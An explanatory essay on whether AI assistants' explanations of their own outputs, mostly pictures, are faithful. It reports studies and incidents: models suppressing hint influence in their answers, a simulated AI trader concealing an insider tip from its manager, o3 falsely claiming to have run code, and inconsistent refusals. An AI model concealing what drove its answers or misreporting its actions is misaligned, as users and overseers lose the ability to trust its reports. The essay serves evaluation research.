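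Young used the same six kinds of hint on twelve open models. The hints included a user's suggestion, a visual pattern, information hidden in metadata and an apparent leak from the grading program. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind, giving 41,832 answers in all. The hints changed 10,276 of the answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. A model's training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

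The rate also depended on the kind of hint, so no single number can describe how faithful a model's reasoning is. The models acknowledged 53.9% of the suggestions from users but 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency. Young also describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

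Grading methods also differ in what they count as an acknowledgement. In earlier work, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the user-suggestion hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore reflect only the choice of grading method.

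In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it when they write the answer. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, chat assistant users who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

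These tests only partly resemble the question about the scarf. In the tests, the model reasons before it answers, while a user normally asks for a reason after seeing the result. If the product keeps the earlier reasoning in the context, the assistant model can consult it. Otherwise it has to construct a reason from what remains. The planted hints were also in text the models had read, whereas the assistant model doesn't read the noise in a separate image generator.

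### How Claude adds two numbers

Researchers can sometimes trace a model's internal computation to find a cause they did not plant. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the approximate total, and the other worked out the last digit from the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95.

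When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey counts such accounts of calculations among self-reports that fail the test of accuracy.

The school method shows that 95 is correct, but it is not how the network got the answer. Claude's training data contain many explanations of addition that people wrote, but none that describe Claude's own two routes. Claude could therefore learn from these how people explain a sum, and had to develop its own way of doing one.

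In this example, Claude did the addition in the same network that later explained it, so a missing connection to another program can't have caused the wrong explanation. A unified multimodal model that draws its own pictures might similarly misdescribe how it chose a colour, because its training data describe how human artists choose colours.

### Changing the claimed cause

Few people can trace a network, but many can test a reason by changing what it claims was the cause. If the scarf is blue because of the sea, a picture without the sea should be less likely to have a blue scarf. The size of the effect is

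D = Pr(blue | sea) − Pr(blue | no sea)

with everything else in the prompt kept the same.

Suppose that 20 of 100 scarves are blue when the prompt mentions the sea, and 5 of 100 when it mentions a meadow instead, so D is 15 percentage points. If replacing the sea with a meadow never turns a scarf blue, about three quarters of the blue scarves on the beach were blue because of the sea (15 / 20). The reason would be true of most of the beach pictures with blue scarves, but not of the original picture, where the scarf was red.

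A tester has to decide which output the reason is about, because "blue" can appear in the picture, in the prompt the assistant model sends to the generator, or in the reply to the user. The table gives invented results for an assistant model that never sees its pictures.

| What the tester counts (invented numbers) | Request with the sea | Request with a meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a blue scarf | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
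| Prompts that ask for a blue scarf | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Replies that call the scarf blue | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Here the sea strongly affects the reply but has no visible effect on the picture. "To match the sea" therefore comes close to explaining why the assistant model wrote "blue", but it is a false explanation of the scarf's colour. A tester who looked only at the replies would see them change with the scenery and might conclude that the explanation was faithful.

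For the pictures, the tester should write the two prompts by hand, change only the scenery, and use the same seeds for both sets. A hundred pictures of each kind are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. If the true rate were 20% in both sets, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 11 points. With 1,000 pictures of each kind, that difference would fall to about 3.5 points.

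Even a clear difference would not prove that the scarf was blue *to match* the sea. Photographs taken at the beach may contain more blue clothing, and the generator may have learned that. Changing the colour of the sea would separate the two explanations. If the prompt asks for a green sea and the scarves become green, the generator tends to match them to the sea. If the scarves stay blue, the beach setting affects their colour but the colour of the sea does not.

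Shkolnikov ran a test of this kind on a different question. In a simulated stock-trading firm, an AI trader called Alpha had bought shares after a secret tip, and its manager then asked whether it had received inside information. Instructing Alpha to maximise returns made the models favour concealing the tip. To test whether this was because concealment protected the gains, Shkolnikov reversed the rule so that concealment would forfeit them. With positively worded questions, the instruction raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 percentage points under the original rule and by 3 points under the reversed one. For Qwen the increases were 9 and 4 points. If the models had been pursuing returns, the instruction should have reduced their preference for concealment under the reversed rule.

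The obvious explanation therefore looks wrong, or at least incomplete. But this comparison was exploratory, and separate checks suggested the models had not reliably taken in the rules about gains and losses. Another claimed cause did pass its test. The models favoured concealment more when the manager did not already know about the tip, by an average of 33 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The difference depended strongly on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones.

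The same method can test written reasoning as a whole. Young recounts that Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably did not produce it. Claude's answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

A claimed cause can pass this test and still be wrong. In the sum, changing 59 to 58 changes the answer to 94, as the school method predicts, but the two routes that the researchers found predict the same answer. Researchers have to intervene inside the network to tell which account is right. A correct reason can also fail the test. If the user had asked for cool colours as well as a beach, either might have been enough to make the scarf blue, in which case removing the sea alone would not change the scarf's colour.

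Lindsey's grounding condition calls for the opposite test, in which the tester changes the real cause and checks whether the explanation changes with it. For the scarf, the tester could add "blue scarf" to some of the prompts that the assistant model sends. A model whose explanations are grounded would cite the prompt in those conversations and say in the others that nobody had specified a colour. A model that answered "to match the sea" in both cases would be ignoring a cause that was in its own context.

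### Stated reasons that are right

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate of almost 90% is evidence that a model can usually mention an influence that is visible in its input. Nisbett and Wilson expected people, too, to identify the real cause when it was noticeable and plausible. Both conditions hold when an assistant model explains a detail that the user asked for, because the request is in the conversation and is the most obvious cause.

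Changing how a model is trained or how it answers can also make its explanations more faithful. Young describes work by Feng and colleagues in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the researchers tested only suggestions from users. Others narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasoning by rewarding consistency during training, or by having a model split a question into smaller ones before answering. Atkinson and colleagues' models also learned to report the weights behind their choices without being directly trained to do so. Such methods could make an assistant model more reliable about its own part in a picture, such as why it added a golden retriever to the prompt.

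The most dependable method is to make the stated reason part of the process that produces the output. In a system called Faithful CoT, Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a small program and then ran the program to get the answer, so the steps in the program are the steps that produced the answer. Drawing in code allows something similar. If a model writes an SVG file that defines one shade of blue and uses it for both the sea and the scarf, the two match by design. Anyone can check this by editing the line that defines the blue and seeing both change colour. The code doesn't show why the model decided to make them match.

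Testers can also check reasons that refer to something visible by editing the picture. Suppose a model looks at four drafts of the dog, picks the second and explains that the scarf is easiest to see there. The tester can edit the scarf out of that draft and ask again in a fresh conversation. If the model still picks the second draft, the scarf was probably not the reason. If it also gives the same explanation, it is describing something that is no longer in the picture. Asadi and colleagues ran an extreme version of this test, removing the images altogether.

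## Cases from products in use

When researchers test the reasons a model gives for its output, they usually introduce the cause themselves. The output of commercial products also has hidden causes, and one research team identified one by switching it off.

### Farm pictures and an undisclosed rewrite

Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, used DALL·E 3 to generate 100 pictures from each of 48 prompts about dairy and pig farms. DALL·E 3 was ChatGPT's image generator at the time, and GPT-4 expanded short prompts before DALL·E 3 received them. OpenAI described this step in its developer documentation but did not tell ordinary users about it on ChatGPT's website or in the app.

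The prompt "A dairy farm" was rewritten as a description of healthy cows in a vast green field under a clear blue sky, and all 100 pictures showed cows on pasture. In the United States, fewer than 3% of lactating cows have access to pasture. When the researchers asked for an accurate picture of what most dairy farms look like, 94% of the pictures still showed pasture. *Guest speaker Sky Sheng*, an account of a talk by the study's lead author, gives one rewritten version of that request, which calls for Holstein cows grazing on lush grass, trees for shade and a large red barn with white trim.

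The researchers then tried to block the rewriting by telling the system to add no detail and use the prompt as it is, an instruction that OpenAI suggests to developers. They also recorded the prompt that DALL·E 3 actually used.

| Request | Animals outdoors, with the usual rewriting (%) | Animals only indoors, with rewriting blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A dairy farm | 100 | 60 |
| A typical dairy farm | 100 | 56 |
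| The reality of most dairy farms | 94 | could not block it |
| A pig farm | 99 | 96 |
| A typical pig farm | 99 | 82 |
| The reality of most pig farms | 91 | could not block it |

For the requests about reality, the instruction only made the rewritten prompts simpler, and the share of outdoor scenes fell to 77% for dairy farms and 81% for pig farms. *Human asymmetries in AI art*, a separate study, used a similar instruction when requesting simple sketches and found that DALL·E 3 often changed the prompt anyway. Sheng and colleagues needed the recorded prompts to know when the instruction had worked.

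IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* reports the 94% for dairy farms and the 96% for pigs indoors. These figures come from different requests, so the before-and-after comparison is between the two versions of "A pig farm", where the share of pictures with pigs only indoors rose from at most 1% to 96%. Most of the planted hints had a far smaller effect on models' answers. The added instruction might have influenced the pictures in some other way, if part of it reached DALL·E 3, but the rewritten prompts mention pasture and mud so often that they are by far the most likely cause.

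The rewriting does not explain everything in the pictures. Farms in rich countries commonly cut pigs' tails short, but one rewritten prompt specified pigs with curly tails. The pigs had curly tails in the indoor pictures too, so blocking the rewriting changed the pigs' surroundings but not their appearance. An accurate explanation of the tails would have to mention DALL·E 3's own tendencies.

DALL·E 3 was not always accurate without the rewriting either. With the rewriting blocked, 4% of its pictures of "a dairy farm" in the United States showed pasture, which is close to the real figure. For New Zealand the share was 29%, although about 99% of dairy cows there have access to pasture. With the rewriting on, nearly all the dairy farms in its pictures looked like real New Zealand farms.

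### What an assistant could say about the pasture

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT why the cows are on grass. If the assistant model can see the picture, it should have no trouble confirming that they are. Sheng and colleagues had GPT-4o sort all 4,800 pictures into indoor, outdoor and unclear scenes, and the first author, who checked every one, changed only 4.8% of the labels. (She could see GPT-4o's label when she checked, which may have made her more likely to agree with it.)

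The reason for the grass is harder to get right. DALL·E 3 drew mostly indoor farms when the rewriting was blocked, so a general preference for pasture in the generator can't be the main explanation. But an assistant that has only the user's request and the picture would have to fall back on general knowledge, and it might answer that most photographs of farms show animals outdoors. That would miss the cause, though it is a reasonable guess even for an expert. Hagendorff and others had predicted that image generators would favour pastoral scenes because they found the same imbalance in public collections of training pictures.

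If the rewritten prompt is still in the assistant's context, it can do better by pointing to the words "lush green grass". In ChatGPT, the assistant model could have just written those words itself, but it still might not know why it added them. OpenAI has published one set of instructions it gave GPT-4 for rewriting, but not the full rules, and Sheng and colleagues can only speculate about why the rewriting favoured pasture. OpenAI introduced the rewriting partly to reduce bias in pictures of people. The researchers call the result disinformation, which they define as deliberate, but their experiment measured the effects of the rewriting, not anyone's intentions.

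No one has tested whether an assistant would miss the rewritten prompt when asked to explain a picture. Sheng and colleagues requested each picture separately through the developer interface, so there was no conversation in which to ask for an explanation, and they do not report asking for one. Because the cause is already known, the study would be easy to extend by asking for an explanation with the rewritten prompt in the context and again with it removed. If the assistant blamed the training photographs both times, it would have overlooked a cause it could read the first time.

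Any such test would now need a different product. According to IBTimes UK, GPT-4o image generation became ChatGPT's default in April 2025, and it is unclear whether the current system draws farms the same way.

### Reasons for refusing a picture

Sheng and colleagues also show examples of ChatGPT refusing to draw common practices in intensive farming. They attribute the refusals to ChatGPT classifying these practices as sensitive content. They may be right, but a refusal message is poor evidence for this, because the model that writes it may have no information about which filter, if any, blocked the picture.

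*A conversation with DALL-E ChatGPT about media and mind control* (Internet Governance Project, 2024) shows how persuasive such a message can be. The user asked why ChatGPT could put something into words but not draw it. ChatGPT answered that there were "stricter boundaries when it comes to visual content", since images are immediate and people can misread them. OpenAI does have separate checks for pictures, so the answer may be true in general. But explaining why a company might want such a rule doesn't establish that the rule stopped this picture.

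A user can check a stated rule more easily than a hidden filter, by making another request that the rule should also forbid. The Guardian did something like this in October 2026, according to Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women's images, Guardian finds*. When asked to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman, Gemini refused and said that it could not remove clothing or head coverings without her consent. When asked to make her look more "Western", it produced a picture of her without the hijab.

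The consent rule therefore did not predict what Gemini did. One possible explanation is that the assistant model applied the rule to the words of the first request, while the second request mentioned no clothing and the image generator removed the hijab. In a similar test by Arab News, Gemini complied with the direct request, so it did not refuse consistently either.

ChatGPT removed the hijab but refused to remove a dress, saying that this could expose the woman's body. That reason is consistent with both decisions. According to Arab News, ChatGPT later conceded that removing a hijab could also wrong the woman by intruding on her privacy or disregarding her dignity or faith. Without the questions that led to this concession, we can't tell whether ChatGPT reconsidered its view or gave way under pressure, as models did in Wu's measurements. Claude had no image-editing feature and said only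 that it would refuse if it had one.

### Restoring photographs that were not there

In June 2026, Kris Kashtanova posted on X that ChatGPT produced strange pictures when asked to restore a photograph that nobody had attached. Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* describes one reporter's attempt to reproduce this. ChatGPT at first correctly replied that there was no attachment, even when the reporter insisted there was. But when the reporter uploaded a plain white image, ChatGPT turned it into a disturbing scene. Gemini returned the white image unchanged but generated pictures when there was no attachment, including one that Android Authority decided not to publish.

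This resembles the mirages that Asadi and colleagues studied, except that the output is a picture instead of a written answer. The user knows what was uploaded, so the scenes were certainly invented. It is less clear which component failed. The assistant model might have treated the white image as a damaged photograph, or it might have passed the file on without analyzing it, and the generator made up something to restore.

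When the reporter asked about the picture, ChatGPT replied that there had been no recoverable content and that the result was "a hallucinated scene rather than a restoration of the uploaded image". This is accurate, but it doesn't require insight into what had gone wrong. Anyone who knew that AI systems invent things could have inferred it from the conversation, which contained a white image, a request to restore it and a question about the strange result. ChatGPT would not have needed to look at the scene it had produced, since any scene made from a blank image is an invention.

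ChatGPT may still have based its reply on the white image. To find out, a tester could upload a faded but legible photograph, get a good restoration and then challenge the result in the same words. If ChatGPT again called the result a hallucinated scene, it would be basing its diagnosis on the complaint. If it defended the restoration, its answer would depend on the upload, though it would still be reading the conversation and not its own internal states.

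Neither outcome would explain why ChatGPT drew a picture instead of objecting. When the reporter pressed this point, ChatGPT said that the criticism was fair and that it should have identified the lack of content, which describes the correct behaviour but not the cause of the error. Android Authority suspects the wording of the prompt, which told the chatbot to create an image without asking questions. This is a better candidate because a user can test it by removing the ban on questions and seeing whether the pictures stop, but the article does not report such a test.

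The reporter felt that Gemini understood the problem better after further questioning, but by then it had probably got a good deal of information about the problem from the questions.

### Grok's apology

From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women and children, for instance to undress them or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) describes how governments around the world reacted.

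Grok's X account then posted what looked like an apology. According to a Los Angeles Times report carried by ArcaMax, the post expressed deep regret for an incident on 28 December in which "I generated" and shared an image. In another reply, Grok wrote that there were "isolated cases" of pictures of minors in minimal clothing and that xAI was improving its safeguards. xAI did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

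Many news organisations treated these posts as statements from someone who would know. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects examples. Reuters' headline began "Grok says", CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem, and Newsweek's headline described Grok as apologising. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that Grok wrote the apology because a user had asked for one.

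User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* reports that Grok is remorseful in some replies but "doubles down" in many others. If the same system expresses regret to one user and defiance to another, neither reply is good evidence of a settled attitude. A person might also say different things to different people, but would remember the incident, whereas Grok's replies could have come entirely from what users wrote and what was already public.

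The apology was right that Grok had produced such images, though the user's request may have supplied that fact. Its use of "I" is more doubtful. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* identifies the image generator as Aurora, a separate component paired with Grok, so the language model was apologising for a picture that another program had made. The apology also called the images "isolated cases", but a model replying to one post has no count of them unless someone provides it. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis that found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one 24-hour period. That figure is not limited to minors, so it does not directly refute the phrase, but it casts doubt on it.

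The claims about repairs were about what people at xAI were doing. X later rolled back the image feature on its platform, but this doesn't mean that Grok knew about the work, because companies nearly always promise improvements when they apologise. One could test this by asking Grok to apologise for an incident that never happened. If it expressed the same regret and promised the same urgent repairs, the real apology would contain no more information about xAI's plans than the false one.

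### Actions that a model had not taken

The earlier cases are mostly about what caused a picture. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce found a simpler kind of false report in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Its replies included false claims that it had taken actions such as running code.

These claims are unusually easy to disprove. The test set-up did not give the model the tools to run a program, so nobody has to look inside the network to know that it hadn't run one. An assistant would be making the same kind of claim about a picture if it said "I checked the image and the scarf is blue" when the system never returned the image. Both statements would be false, and the claim to have checked would make the user more likely to believe the one about the scarf.

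Many of these claims would be true of a human programmer given the same task, so the model may have been imitating how people describe such work, as Gemini probably did with its elephant poem. If so, the claims are confabulation rather than lies. Lying is also a weaker explanation when a claim brings the model no benefit, as is often the case. However, the behaviour alone can't rule out that training also rewarded the model for sounding as if it had checked its work.

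The finding does not apply directly to the released product. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the released models could run Python, search the web, generate images, and crop or transform a picture while reasoning about it. A claim to have zoomed in on the scarf could therefore be true, but users can check it only if they can see the record of tool calls.

OpenAI has since retired o3, and its successors make fewer factual mistakes. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. But these figures cover factual errors in general. They don't measure how often a model claims to have done things it didn't do, which may not have fallen.

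### Two small cases

Models sometimes misreport what they drew even when they certainly have access to the drawing. In April 2024, AI Weirdness asked ChatGPT to draw the word "BLUFF" out of ordinary keyboard characters. The result looked like "BLLk", but when asked what the drawing said, ChatGPT answered "BLUFF". When it was shown the same characters in a new chat, without the request, it answered "ERROR".

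Because the drawing was text in the conversation, the mistake can't have come from a missing image. The change of answer suggests that "BLUFF" came from the request. The second answer also shows that ChatGPT could not read the drawing at all, so having access to it was of little use. A language model receives such a drawing as one line of characters after another, and has to work out which marks sit above each other to recognise a letter. The request made this failure easy to miss. If the drawing had been better, a tester who saw only the first conversation would have counted the answer as correct.

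In the same article, Gemini was asked for a hidden 3D dove and drew a plainly visible one. Asked to describe the picture, it declined to reveal the "hidden" image, then mentioned that it was a dove and gave tips for seeing it. When the writer uploaded one of the doves in a new chat, Gemini described an ordinary dove and discussed which species it might be. The writer theorizes that Gemini used its image reader only for uploads. Both answers would also fit if Gemini had received its own picture but relied on the request instead.

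The second small case concerns which program made a picture. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o image generation gradually in March 2025, so for a while some ChatGPT users got pictures from GPT-4o and others from DALL·E. Willison reported in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* that nothing on the screen showed which program had made a picture. OpenAI later added a note to pictures from DALL·E.

Willison describes confusion among users but does not report asking ChatGPT which generator it had used. ChatGPT could have answered correctly if its instructions or the tool's name identified the generator. Otherwise it would have had to rely on its training, which might predate the change, or on the picture's style, if it had access to the picture. The later note helped users, but a label in the interface does not necessarily enter the model's context.

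The rollout also makes other people's evidence harder to interpret. A ChatGPT screenshot from that month might show a picture drawn within GPT-4o or one drawn by a separate program, and the date alone isn't enough to tell which. What the assistant model could have known about the picture depends on how it was drawn.

### Why single cases are weak evidence

Shared conversations can show that an error is possible but not how often it happens, because people share the ones that are funny, alarming or surprisingly wise. If a million users each ask an assistant one question about its pictures and it answers 99% of them correctly, there are still 10,000 wrong answers to share. Android Authority doesn't report how many attempts produced strange pictures, and AI Weirdness tried the "BLUFF" question on one drawing.

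The questions in these cases were also often leading. A user who asks for an apology has already implied that something went wrong, and one who asks why a picture is disturbing has already said that it is. The model can base a fitting answer on those words. Testers can reduce this problem by asking a neutral question first, repeating it in new conversations and including some cases where the complaint is false.

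Many of the systems have also changed. ChatGPT no longer uses DALL·E 3 by default, o3 is out of service, and companies can alter instructions or filters without changing a product's name. If someone can't reproduce a case, the original may have been a fluke, the company may have fixed the problem, or the new user may have got a different version.

Most of these cases are limited by the lack of a record of the model's context. A screenshot shows what the user saw, but it usually leaves out the system's instructions, the rewritten prompt, any messages from filters and whether the picture went back to the assistant model. The farm study is more informative because the researchers kept each rewritten prompt, made 100 pictures for every request and published their data. To learn as much from an assistant's explanations, someone would need to save the conversation in the same detail, including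 the parts the product hides.
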